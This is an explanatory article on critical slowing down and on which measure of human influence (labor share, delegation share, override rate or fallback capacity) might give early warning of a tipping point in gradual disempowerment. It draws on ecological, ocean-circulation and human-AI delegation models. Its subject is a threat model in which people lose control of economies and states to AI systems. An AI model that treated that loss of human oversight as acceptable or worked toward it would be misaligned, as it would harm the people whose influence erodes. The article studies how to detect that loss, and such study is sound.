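# Which measure of human influence would slow down before a tipping point

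## What is slowing down, and what would be measured in the case of human influence?

Before some systems tip from one state into another, they take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Ecologists and climate scientists look for it in records of lakes, fisheries and ocean currents because it can warn of a collapse before it begins. Some researchers now worry that human influence over society could also have a tipping point, as people and institutions pass more of their decisions to AI systems. If it did, and if it were the kind that slowing down precedes, detecting the slowdown would require a measure recorded over time, and human influence has no ready-made measure. Would the slowdown appear in the share of income that goes to workers, the share of decisions that goes to AI, the rate at which people overrule AI, or some measure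 of how well people could manage without it?

### A ball in a flattening valley

A tipping point is a value of a slowly changing condition at which a system's present state stops being stable and the system moves to another state. The idea began in sociology and later spread to the natural sciences (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*). In a standard example, nutrients wash into a shallow lake for years while the water stays clear, and then at some load the lake turns turbid. Cutting the nutrients back to just below that load does not clear it again. Several mathematical structures can produce such behavior (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*). Ecologists most often invoke the saddle-node (or fold) bifurcation, in which a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish.

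A system approaching a tipping point is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a low hill on one side and a long drop beyond the hill. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and the shape of the ground represents the conditions. The ball moves as if through syrup, so it has no momentum and its speed depends only on the slope under it. After a small knock, it rolls back to the bottom. As the conditions slowly change, the valley grows shallower and its floor and the hilltop draw together. The ball still rests at the bottom, but the slopes around it are gentler, so it takes longer to return after a knock. At the tipping point, the valley floor and the hilltop merge into a level ledge, and the ball rolls down the drop.

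The simplest equation with this behavior is

dx/dt = −(x² + λ)

where x is the state and λ is the slowly changing condition, which starts below 0 and rises. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use a slightly more general version to model an ocean current. While λ is negative, the system can rest at two values of x. One is √|λ|, the bottom of the valley, and the other is −√|λ|, the top of the hill. To see how fast the ball returns to the bottom, write x = √|λ| + y, where y is a small displacement. The equation becomes dy/dt = −2√|λ|·y − y². For small y the squared term hardly matters, so the displacement dies away exponentially at the rate 2√|λ|. That is the recovery rate, the fraction of a small disturbance that disappears per unit of time. As λ rises to 0, the recovery rate falls to 0.

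Nobody needs to wait for a single large knock in order to see this, because real systems receive small ones all the time. Suppose random shocks add σ² to the variance of y per unit of time. Recovery works against them. If y shrinks at a given rate, y² shrinks at twice that rate, so recovery removes 2 × rate × variance per unit of time. The two balance when

variance = σ² / (2 × rate).

The autocorrelation, the correlation of the series with its own value one step earlier, follows from the same picture. Between one observation and the next, a displacement shrinks by the factor exp(−rate × sampling interval), and the new shocks have nothing to do with the old displacement. Therefore

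autocorrelation = exp(−rate × sampling interval).

A falling recovery rate pushes both quantities up, and their joint rise is the usual warning signal.

Take a system whose recovery rate starts at 1 per month and falls to 0.1 per month, with shocks of constant strength:

| λ | Recovery rate per month | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Variance | Autocorrelation, monthly data | Autocorrelation, yearly data |
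|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1 | 1 month | 0.5σ² | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| −0.0625 | 0.5 | 2 months | σ² | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| −0.0025 | 0.1 | 10 months | 5σ² | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The variance rises tenfold, and a typical swing (the standard deviation) grows a little more than threefold. But most of this comes late. Because of the square root, λ has to cover three quarters of its distance to the tipping point before the recovery rate halves, and 99 percent before the rate falls to a tenth. By then, the distance from the valley floor to the hilltop has also shrunk tenfold. Measured in typical swings, the hilltop is about 32 times nearer, so an unlucky run of shocks may carry the system over before λ reaches 0.

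The last column matters for anyone hoping to use official statistics, because many are published only once a year. A system that recovers within a month or two leaves almost no autocorrelation in yearly data, so its recovery rate can halve without visibly changing that column. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) makes the general point that sampling must be fast enough to catch the recoveries, while the underlying condition changes much more slowly. The record must also be long. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, telling the variance in the bottom row from that in the top row at the 95 percent confidence level takes a window of about 100 months, during which λ should hardly change. If λ stands for something like the capability of AI, it is unlikely to stay that steady for eight years.

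Slowing down before a tipping point has been observed in experiments. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes yeast populations that experimenters disturbed at dilution factors of 1,800, 1,700 and 1,600, each closer to a tipping point than the last. The populations took longer to return to equilibrium as the factor fell. In the laboratory, experimenters could disturb the populations deliberately and repeat this seven times under the same conditions, which is mostly not possible in a society.

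Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list three kinds of tipping that can occur without this warning. Random fluctuations can throw a system out of a valley that has not flattened. Conditions can change too fast for the system to follow, even if it would have stayed stable under slower change. One large shock can also push the system out by itself. Their review also describes cases in which the valley narrows and steepens before the transition, so that variance and autocorrelation fall. A rise in variance alone is weak evidence of an approaching tipping point, because stronger shocks (a larger σ) also raise variance in a stable system. In the simple model above, autocorrelation does not depend on σ, which is one reason to measure both.

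### The argument that human influence could slip away

These methods may be useful in AI governance because some researchers fear that humans will lose influence gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, and contrast it with scenarios in which an AI system suddenly seizes control. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently serve human preferences fairly well. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' labor and taxes has a reason to look after them even when no election is near.

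AI that replaces human labor and thought would remove much of that need. It could also weaken the deliberate controls, because losses in one domain spread to others. Economic power shapes what people read and whom they elect, and cultural change alters how they spend and vote. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, without any single dramatic step. They ask researchers to find the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence would be critically compromised, to distinguish AI uses that help people from those that displace them, and to measure which interventions work.

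They also propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they start with labor's share of income and add measures of who makes decisions, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural metrics include the fraction of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation (as a proxy for whether people can still understand it), AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and the power of democratic mechanisms to change outcomes.

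These proposals mostly track levels, which differ from warning signals. If AI's share of corporate decisions climbs from 20 to 60 percent, the climb shows how much decision-making companies have handed to AI. Any slowing down would appear in how the share fluctuates around that trend and how long each fluctuation lasts. Few authors have gone beyond levels to these fluctuations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the call for thresholds and suggests that methods akin to time series forecasting might detect disempowerment before the worst effects, but says the concept first needs a formal definition.

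A hospital might let an AI system admit patients without a doctor's review during a bad flu season, then bring the reviews back. Human control would fall and then recover. At a recovery rate of 1 per month, about a third of the drop would remain after one month. At a rate of 0.1, it would take ten months to shrink that far, and the next flu season would be near. The slowly changing condition might be how capable and cheap AI is compared with staff. As AI improves on both counts, each return to human review would take longer because there would be less reason to go back and fewer people who remember how.

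All this assumes that a tipping point exists, which nobody has established. Reinforcing loops like those Kulveit and colleagues describe contribute to tipping points, but a system can have them and still change smoothly if other forces hold them in check. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize, resist and change their minds, so the path may branch or reverse. In terms of the valley, such reactions steepen the slopes. If they grow stronger as AI spreads, the recovery rate need not fall, and a search for slowing down would find nothing because no tipping point is approaching. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a problem which unfolds gradually gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. That argument is weaker against a tipping point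 than against a steady decline, because responding late can have severe consequences when there is a fold.

The evidence for a tipping point is theoretical. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) finds a sharp threshold, but only in a model of human skill and AI use. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which normal institutional processes could no longer rebuild human capacity, but leaves open where it lies. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that several theories suggest a threshold but that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion. The tipping point is therefore an assumption, but it is worth making because people have to choose what to record years before anyone could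 test that assumption.

### Four candidates

A small accounting firm can illustrate all four measures.

- **Labor share** is the part of national or business income that goes to workers. If the firm has $1 million left after paying its suppliers, and $550,000 of it goes to wages and benefits, its labor share is 55 percent.
- **Delegation share** is the fraction of tasks or decisions in a domain that people hand to AI. If an AI system prepares 700 of the firm's 1,000 tax returns, the delegation share is 70 percent.
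- **Override rate** is the fraction of the AI outputs reviewed by people that those people reject or change. Suppose the accountants check 200 of the 700 returns and correct 10. The override rate is 5 percent, because the 500 returns that nobody checked do not count.
- **Fallback capacity** is how well people and institutions could do the work if the AI were withdrawn. If the system fails in the busy season and the staff can finish only 420 of those 700 returns on time and to the usual standard, fallback capacity is 60 percent by that measure.

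Kulveit and colleagues already include labor share and something close to delegation share among their metrics. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which is similar to fallback capacity. The firm can get labor share from its books and delegation share from its software logs. Measuring an override rate requires somebody to review the work, and measuring fallback capacity requires an outage or a drill.

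All four are observables, meaning quantities that can be measured from a system, whether or not they govern its behavior. A state variable is a quantity whose present value helps determine how the system changes next. The fuel in a car's tank is a state variable, but the needle on the gauge is only an observable, so moving it to "full" would not make the car go farther. Similarly, if the accounting firm changed its definition of an "AI-prepared" return, its reported delegation share could jump overnight while its staff, habits and prospects stayed the same. But if half of its experienced accountants left, its prospects would change immediately, perhaps before any published number did.

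The same quantity can be both the variable that slows down and the one that is measured. Actual delegation may well be a state variable, if people who hand over more work one year lose practice and so hand over more the next. Yet the post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that figures for AI adoption do not clearly track disempowerment, since people who use AI to write all of their code are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense. It counts "rubber-stamping" of AI decisions as a better sign. This problem is worse for a warning signal, because the formulas for variance and autocorrelation describe the variable that is losing its stability, and a measure only loosely tied to that variable may not show the signal.

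## Why can one quantity slow down while another in the same system does not?

A ball in a one-dimensional valley can only roll back and forth, so there is only one thing to measure, but lakes, hospitals and economies have many state variables. As such a system nears a tipping point, it usually recovers more and more slowly from disturbances along one combination of those variables, while disturbances along other combinations die away about as fast as before. A quantity that barely depends on the slowing combination may therefore show no slowing.

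A house with two rooms, an open door between them and a failing thermostat behaves this way. Let a and b be how far each room is from its set temperature. The thermostat pulls each room back at the rate k, and air moving through the door evens out the difference:

da/dt = −k·a − m(a − b)

db/dt = −k·b − m(b − a)

Adding the two equations shows that the sum a + b shrinks at the rate k. Subtracting them shows that the difference a − b shrinks at the rate k + 2m. Suppose m is 2 per hour and the thermostat weakens until k has fallen from 1 per hour to 0.1. The recovery rate of the sum falls tenfold, but that of the difference falls only from 5 per hour to 4.1, because the exchange through the door has not changed.

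This system has two eigenvectors, which are patterns of displacement that keep their shape as they shrink, each at its own rate. In the first, both rooms are too warm by the same amount. In the second, one room is as much too warm as the other is too cold. Any other displacement is a mixture of the two. If one room is 2 degrees too warm and the other is at the right temperature, the displacement is 1 degree of shared warmth plus 1 degree of contrast. With the weak thermostat, the contrast is almost gone after an hour, but 90 percent of the shared warmth remains.

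The slow direction is the eigenvector whose recovery rate falls to 0 at the tipping point. (A house does not tip, but the arithmetic close to a tipping point is the same.) An observable's loading is how strongly it responds to movement along the slow direction. With independent shocks of strength σ² in each room, the variances are:

| Observable | Strong thermostat (k = 1) | Weak thermostat (k = 0.1) | Growth |
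|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both rooms, a + b | 1.00σ² | 10.00σ² | 10 times |
| One room, a | 0.30σ² | 2.56σ² | 8.5 times |
| Difference, a − b | 0.20σ² | 0.24σ² | 1.2 times |

The difference has a loading of 0, so it barely registers that the thermostat is failing. But a good loading is not enough. Suppose that the only disturbance is somebody moving a fan heater back and forth, which warms one room exactly as much as it cools the other. Then the sum never moves, and even a thermometer in a single room records a rise in variance of only about a fifth. The shocks have to push the system along the slow direction too. Both conditions appear in one formula:

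variance of the observable = loading² × push / (2 × recovery rate) + everything else

where "push" is the variance that shocks add along the slow direction per unit of time. If either the loading or the push is 0, the first term is 0 no matter how slow the recovery. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Beyond Critical Slowing Down*, state the same requirement for noisy systems with many variables: a slow mode matters only if its coefficient is not negligible for the chosen observable and the chosen perturbation.

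### A predator that collapses without warning

Either condition can fail in ordinary models. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, simulated a prey species with juveniles and adults, and a predator that eats only the adults. They slowly raised the predator's death rate. The predator population collapses when that rate reaches about 0.553, in a fold like the one in the shallow lake.

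They started at a death rate of 0.4 and raised it in steps of 0.001. At each step they ran the model for 60,000 time units and measured the fluctuations over the last 50,000. The disturbances were small random changes in the death rates, which they applied in four ways:

| Whose death rate fluctuates | Juveniles | Adults | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juveniles only | Warning | None | None |
| Adults only | None | None | None |
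| All three, independently | Warning | None | None |
| All three, identically | None | None | None |

The predators showed no warning signal under any of the four designs, although they are the population that collapses. When only the adults' death rate fluctuated, or all three death rates fluctuated identically, autocorrelation even fell in every population as the collapse approached.

In the model, predators multiply when adults are plentiful and dwindle when adults are scarce, which keeps the number of adults close to a fixed level. The slowdown occurs in the number of juveniles. Juveniles mature or die at a combined rate of J/(1 + J²) + 0.05J, where J is their density. This rate peaks at a J of about 1.12 and then falls, because crowding slows maturation. At the tipping point, births equal this peak rate. With slightly more births, juveniles accumulate, fewer of them mature, and the predators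 run out of adults to eat. Just before the tipping point, extra juveniles hardly increase the combined rate, so a surplus takes very long to disappear.

Linearizing the equations at the tipping point (keeping only the effects of small displacements) gives the loadings. Along the slow direction, when juvenile density rises by 1, predator density falls by about 0.09 and adult density does not change. This direction describes only small displacements around the equilibrium, so it does not necessarily show which quantity collapses afterwards, when the system moves far from that equilibrium.

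The same calculation explains the effects of the shocks. If a few extra adults die, the predators decline and adult numbers then overshoot, which makes up the missing births and leaves nothing along the slow direction. If all three death rates rise together, more juveniles die, but so do more predators, which spares adults that then produce more juveniles. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving about a tenth of the push from the juvenile deaths alone, and so about a hundredth of the variance. This could matter in a society, where a recession or a pandemic hits many variables at once, though whether the effects cancel depends on how the variables interact.

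Boerlijst and colleagues checked whether the lack of warning depended on the set-up. When adults were the target, it persisted with longer-memory noise, with direct disturbances of population numbers, and near the system's other fold. In a larger published model with three levels of the food chain and individuals of different body sizes, juvenile and adult consumers again showed no warning signs. The researchers conclude that such cases are not extremely rare but leave open how common they are.

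Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, distinguish failures like these from cases where a signal exists but there are too few data to detect it. More data of the same kind would not have helped someone counting predators. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that surveys of exploited fish stocks often count only the older fish. An accounting firm could make a similar mistake if it counted the tax returns it filed but not the trainees learning to prepare them.

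### A measurement that is only partly aligned

Most real measurements probably fall somewhere between the juveniles and the adults in that model: they load on the slow direction, but also pick up a good deal else. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, work out how much this delays a warning. Let X be the system's position along the slow direction, which behaves like the ball in the flattening valley, with its tipping point at λ = 0. Let Y be a combination of other variables, at right angles to X, that recovers at a constant rate β and knows no tipping point. The observer records

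Z = cos θ·X + sin θ·Y

where θ is the angle between the measurement and the slow direction, so that cos θ is the loading. At an angle of 0 the observer sees X alone, and at 90 degrees Y alone. The variance of the record is

Var(Z) = σX²/(4√|λ|) + σY²/(2β)

where σX² and σY² are the strengths of the two sets of shocks as they reach Z. The first term grows without limit as λ approaches 0. The second never changes, and it can bury the first for most of the way.

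Suppose σX² = 1, σY² = 10 and β = 1, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees if shocks are equally strong in both directions. The system starts at λ = −0.5, and the observer raises the alarm when the variance has risen by 50 percent. The first term is initially 0.35. Someone who observes X alone waits for it to reach 0.53, which happens at λ ≈ −0.22. Someone who observes Z starts from a variance of 0.35 + 5 = 5.35 and waits for 8.03. Because the 5 is constant, the first term must grow to 3.03, more than eight times its initial value, which happens at λ ≈ −0.007.

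| Strength of the irrelevant shocks, σY² | λ at the alarm | Distance to the tipping point already covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (X alone) | −0.22 | 56% |
| 1 | −0.10 | 79% |
| 10 | −0.007 | 98.6% |
| 100 | −0.0001 | 99.98% |

Autocorrelation is diluted in the same way, because Z's autocorrelation is an average of those of X and Y, weighted by how much each contributes to Z's variance. With one observation per unit of time, the autocorrelation of X rises from 0.24 to 0.39 between λ = −0.5 and λ = −0.22, while that of Z rises only from 0.36 to 0.37.

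An observer who does not know about Y will also misjudge the remaining distance. If there were only X, that distance would be proportional to 1/variance², so a 50 percent rise in variance would leave 1/1.5², or 44 percent, of the original distance. In the example with σY² = 10, only 1.4 percent remains. Most of the variance is irrelevant and constant, so the total grows slowly, and the observer mistakes this for a slow approach to the tipping point. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the true remaining distance is always smaller than the estimate as long as the irrelevant fluctuations stay steady.

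In another example, the ball has momentum, so its speed is a separate state variable. As the tipping point approaches, the variance of the position grows without limit, but the variance of the speed does not change. Something similar can happen when analysts convert a series of levels into a series of changes. In the simple model without momentum, if the recovery rate falls from 1 per month to 0.1, the variance of the level rises tenfold, while the variance of its month-to-month change rises by only about half. A statistic published as a growth rate could therefore lose most of a signal that the underlying level carries.

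### The strength of an ocean current

Climate scientists have met this problem with the strength of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, which is its main measure and the one many of them would have picked first. The circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water south at depth, and its strength is the volume of water it moves per second.

*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) describes the best-known case of a silent collapse. The researchers used a climate model that simulates the ocean and atmosphere together, and added fresh water to the North Atlantic at a very slowly rising rate. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened gradually for about 1,750 model years, then fell from about 10 million cubic meters per second to 2 million within a century. Over the full run,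 the variance and autocorrelation of the circulation's strength declined as the collapse approached. Within shorter windows, both could rise or fall depending on the years chosen.

The amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across 34°S, at the southern edge of the Atlantic, is a less familiar measure, but it did better. The variance of this transport rose consistently and significantly. It reflects the feedback that researchers suspect drives the collapse. A weaker circulation carries less salt north, and this weakens the circulation further.

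A much simpler model suggests why the strength of the circulation could be a poor choice. In *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024) analyzed a classic two-variable model of the circulation, in which T and S are the scaled differences in temperature and salinity between equatorial and polar waters. The strength is T − S, since heat makes water lighter and salt makes it heavier. Near the tipping point, T and S mostly rise or fall together in the slow fluctuations, so the fluctuations largely cancel in T − S but add up in T + S. The strength corresponds to the difference between the rooms in the two-room house example. In one simulation, the variance of T − S still doubled, but the variance of T + S rose much more, and that of 2T − S showed almost no increase.

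Lohmann and colleagues then compared 83 observables in a global ocean model. The standard deviation of deep-water temperature and salinity in the northern and tropical Atlantic at least doubled as the circulation approached collapse. Fluctuations in the circulation's strength shrank slightly, though more than those of any other observable. But nobody has monitored the deep Atlantic well enough for long enough to use the better measures, deep-water temperature and salinity, which change so slowly that a useful record would have to be very long.

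Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, however, found rising autocorrelation and variance in the strength of the circulation in a different coupled model. The clarity of these signals depended on the latitude, and they gave up to 250 years of warning after about 550 years of monitoring. So the strength of the circulation can fail to give warning despite its importance, but it does not always fail. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, makes the general point that an established summary of a system's state may clearly distinguish the present state from the collapsed one and still show no increase in fluctuations beforehand. Labor share and delegation share are attractive for much the same reason as the strength of the circulation, because they summarize what people care about, but we can infer little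 about their loadings from that.

Searching through many observables for one whose variability rises does not solve the problem, because some will rise for reasons unrelated to tipping. Lohmann notes that in a simulated collapse of the circulation, researchers found about as many regions and variables with a significant decrease in variability as with a large increase.

### Why "eventually" may be too late

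A loading of exactly 0 is arguably rare in practice. In the formula for Z, the variance grows without limit unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so a measurement at any other angle eventually reveals the danger. Lohmann and colleagues accept this in theory for an observable that depends on all the state variables. In *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions*, Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024) argue that warnings often work without any knowledge of the slow direction, because a rise in variance along it very likely shows up in most measurements of the system. However, they note that a measurement at right angles to that direction can miss the signal completely.

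The reply is right about the limit, but a warning is only useful if it comes some time before then. If λ moved steadily from −0.5 to 0 over 20 years, the observer of X in the example above would raise the alarm with almost nine years left. The observer of Z would have a little over three months, and even that assumes both could read the variance instantly and without error.

An unlucky run of shocks may also tip the system before the alarm for Z goes off. By the time of that alarm, the hilltop is about 1/25 as far away as it was at the start, measured in typical swings of X.

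Even a perfectly aligned measurement can give a late warning if conditions change quickly. Lohmann simulated the simple model 10,000 times while λ rose from −1 to 1 in 15 time units, and tracked X itself. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after λ had passed 0. In practice only one record is available, and variance estimated from single records, with the trend removed, increased much less than variance across the full set of simulations.

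### What a good observable needs

For any proposed measure of human influence, these results amount to five tests.

1. **It loads on the slow direction.** Evidence for this can come from a model of the mechanism or from a deliberate disturbance, if the measure takes longer to recover than it used to. Models of AI delegation imply loadings of their own, and there are methods for estimating the slow direction from many time series at once. That a measure is important, or that its level is changing, is not evidence of loading.

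2. **Disturbances push the system along the slow direction.** If they do not, no choice of observable will help. Experimenters can sometimes supply the missing push, as they did with the yeast populations.

3. **Observations come faster than the system recovers.** This has to hold from the beginning, when recovery is quickest.

4. **The noise is steady.** Suppose half the variance of a survey-based measure is sampling error, and the statistical agency then makes the survey four times as large. The error variance falls by three quarters, which would hide a 75 percent rise in the variance of the system itself. Meanwhile autocorrelation would rise even in a perfectly stable system, because less of each figure is random error. The shocks can change as well. In a predator-prey model in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise* (2023),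 the shocks to the prey weaken as the prey decline. Their variance therefore falls on the way to the tipping point while their autocorrelation rises.

5. **The record is long, and conditions change slowly while it accumulates.** The relative error of a measured variance is roughly √(2/(recovery rate × length of record)), so the slower the recovery, the longer the record has to be. The eight years or so that suffice when recovery takes one month become more than 80 when it takes ten. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, compare a system's response time with the time over which outside conditions change. They put the ratio at roughly 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest, where it should be well below 1. A public agency that needs three years to hire and train replacements for lost staff would have a ratio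 of about 1 if AI changed its work substantially every three years.

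## Which variable slows down in models of delegation and skill?

We can calculate whether a measure loads on the slow direction by modeling the mechanism. Several groups published such models in 2026. The models track how much work people hand to AI and how well those people could still do it alone, which roughly correspond to delegation share and fallback capacity. As AI improves in these models, delegation recovers more slowly from disturbances. The slowing is much less visible in skill, partly because skill always recovers slowly.

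### Two equations

The model in *The enrichment paradox* has two variables, each ranging from 0 to 1. H is human capability, the skill people would show without AI as a fraction of full competence. D is the fraction of tasks they delegate to AI. The slowly changing condition is K, the AI's capability on the same scale as H.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

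The first term of the skill equation represents learning, at the rate α. It includes the factor 1 − D because people learn only from tasks they still do, and the factor 1 − H because they learn less as they approach full competence. The factor H + ε reflects how new skill builds on old skill, and the small constant ε lets people relearn from almost nothing. The second term represents forgetting, at the rate β, and grows with the share of work that people no longer practice.

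In the delegation equation, the γ term makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The δ term represents peer pressure, which pushes delegation up more strongly the more common it already is. Both terms contain D(1 − D), so delegation changes slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

The simulations use α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 per time step. For example, the staff of an accounting firm might have 90 percent of full skill and give 20 percent of their tax returns to an AI with K = 0.85. In one step, learning adds 0.0036 to their skill and forgetting removes 0.0054, so their skill falls. Delegation drops by 0.004 because the AI is slightly worse than the staff, but peer pressure raises it by 0.016, so the firm delegates more overall.

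The model has two stable states. In the autonomous state (H = 1, D = 0), people keep full skill and delegate nothing. In the dependent state (H = 0, D = 1), they have lost their skill and delegate everything. The autonomous state is stable as long as K is below 1, and the dependent state is stable at any K. A saddle point lies between them, like a mountain pass between two valleys. As with the hilltop in the one-dimensional example, a population on one side of the ridge drifts back to autonomy, and one on the other side drifts into dependence.

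As K rises, the pass moves toward the autonomous state. It lies at 28 percent delegation when K is 0.5, at 9 percent when K is 0.85 and at 3 percent when K is 0.95. At K = 1, where the AI matches a fully skilled person, the pass reaches the autonomous state, which then loses its stability. This is a transcritical bifurcation, in which the two states cross and exchange stability instead of vanishing as they do in the shallow lake's fold.

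### A shock to skill fades, but a shock to delegation lingers

The researchers list the recovery rates at the autonomous state but do not work out which variable would show the slowing. That step follows from their equations. Write h = 1 − H for the skill that people are missing, and keep only the effects of small h and small D:

dh/dt = −α(1 + ε)·h + β·D

dD/dt = −γ(1 − K)·D

The published formulas for the derivatives give the same coefficients. The two recovery rates are α(1 + ε) and γ(1 − K). Only the second depends on K, and it falls to 0 as K approaches 1.

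Suppose first that only skill falls, as when a few experienced accountants retire from a firm that delegates nothing. D stays at 0 because nothing in its equation moves it from 0. The skill shortfall therefore shrinks at the rate α(1 + ε), or about 5 percent per step, however capable the AI is.

By contrast, if a shock raises delegation, as when the firm hands over some work during a busy season, D returns to 0 at the rate γ(1 − K), and the staff practice less until it does. When K is close to 1, delegation falls so slowly that skill has time to settle at the level where learning balances forgetting, α(1 + ε)h = βD. Each percentage point of remaining delegation then lowers skill by β/(α(1 + ε)) points, or about 0.6 points with the simulation values. The slow direction is therefore mostly delegation, and skill follows it, with a loading of about −0.6 if delegation has a loading of 1.

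At K = 0.98, a small disturbance to skill alone shrinks to 37 percent of its original size in about 20 steps. A disturbance to delegation takes 100 steps to shrink that much, and it keeps skill lower the whole time.

The next table shows what an observer would see if independent shocks of equal strength hit both variables. It does not account for the limits of 0 and 1 on each variable, which matter for any share close to zero.

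| K | Recovery rate of delegation | Recovery rate of skill alone | Variance of delegation, relative to K = 0.5 | Variance of skill, relative to K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 50 | 4.2 |

Skill is the slower variable until K ≈ 0.90, because learning takes time. Above that, delegation is slower. At K = 0.5, skill has an autocorrelation of about 0.95 from one step to the next and delegation only 0.78, so an observer looking for the slowest variable would wrongly choose skill. The warning sign is the rise in delegation's autocorrelation, which reaches 0.93 by K = 0.85, while skill's hardly changes.

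This warning also comes earlier than it would before a fold, where most of the slowing happens close to the tipping point. Here the recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance, 1 − K, so it halves when K covers half of that distance.

### The threshold near 0.85

The best-known number in *The enrichment paradox* is a critical AI capability (K) of about 0.85. It comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, run 50 times at each of 50 values of K, with a 5 percent chance at each step that the AI was unavailable. Average final skill was above 0.80 for K below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, to 0.16 at K = 0.90 and to 0.05 at K = 0.95. The researchers place the threshold where this curve is steepest.

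But the autonomous state is stable up to K = 1. The researchers attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations that carry people over the ridge, but the starting point seems a more likely explanation. Each run begins at roughly H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, and at K = 0.85 the pass is at H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. The simulated people therefore start with less skill and more delegation than at the pass, and the averaged equations take them to the dependent state even without noise. The same happens at K = 0.80, but at K = 0.70 they return to autonomy. With the amount of noise in the simulation, people who are already at the autonomous state at K = 0.85 are about seven typical swings of delegation away from the pass. When the researchers started the averaged equations at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 instead, skill stayed near its maximum until K was close to 1.

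So the value 0.85 depends partly on where people start. Recovery from small disturbances does not fail at this value of K, and someone who waited for recovery to become very slow before acting would be waiting for something that happens later.

### What the calibration covers

The researchers estimated the forgetting rate β from four studies, using one number from each. For example, after endoscopists had used AI for 12 weeks, their detection of precancerous growths without it fell by 21 percent, which gives β = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or 0.02 per week. The same formula gives 0.047 per session for students who used a chatbot, 0.01 per month for drivers who used GPS and 0.002 per month for pilots who used autopilot. Because each estimate uses only one observation, the formula would fit any decline, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the inputs are also rough. The researchers converted a correlation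 between GPS use and spatial memory into a 30 percent decline, and when 38 percent of pilots failed a test, they treated this as a 38 percent loss of skill among pilots in general.

A second test used 102 national mathematics scores from PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With internet adoption standing in for delegation, a three-parameter version of the skill equation accounted for 95 percent of the variation, a good fit for so few parameters. But internet use is a poor proxy for handing mathematics to an AI, and much else changed in those countries' schools over two decades. The researchers accept that the fit does not establish a cause.

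The bigger problem for slowing down is that all of this concerns only the skill equation. The PISA fit takes delegation as given, and the researchers did not estimate γ or δ from any data. The warning signal depends on γ(1 − K), so the part of the model that would produce it is uncalibrated.

The learning rate α is not settled either. It is 1 in the fits to the four studies, 0.05 in the simulations and 0.013 in the PISA fit. The loadings therefore differ greatly: each lingering point of delegation lowers skill by 0.6 points with the simulation values, about 0.3 with the PISA values and less than 0.05 with the four-study values. If γ stays at 0.5, the capability K above which delegation is the slower variable rises from 0.90 to about 0.97 with the PISA value of α. With α = 1, delegation is slower at every K.

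The paper also has smaller gaps. The researchers report that the threshold falls when AI covers a broader range of tasks, but this "scope" appears in neither equation. Their table of how the threshold responds to each parameter comes from an earlier set of simulations with different baseline values. The supplement also estimates that a population without any skill would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of it after AI is removed, but solving their skill equation with the same parameters gives about 92. Recovery in the model is therefore slow, but it would not take the centuries they suggest.

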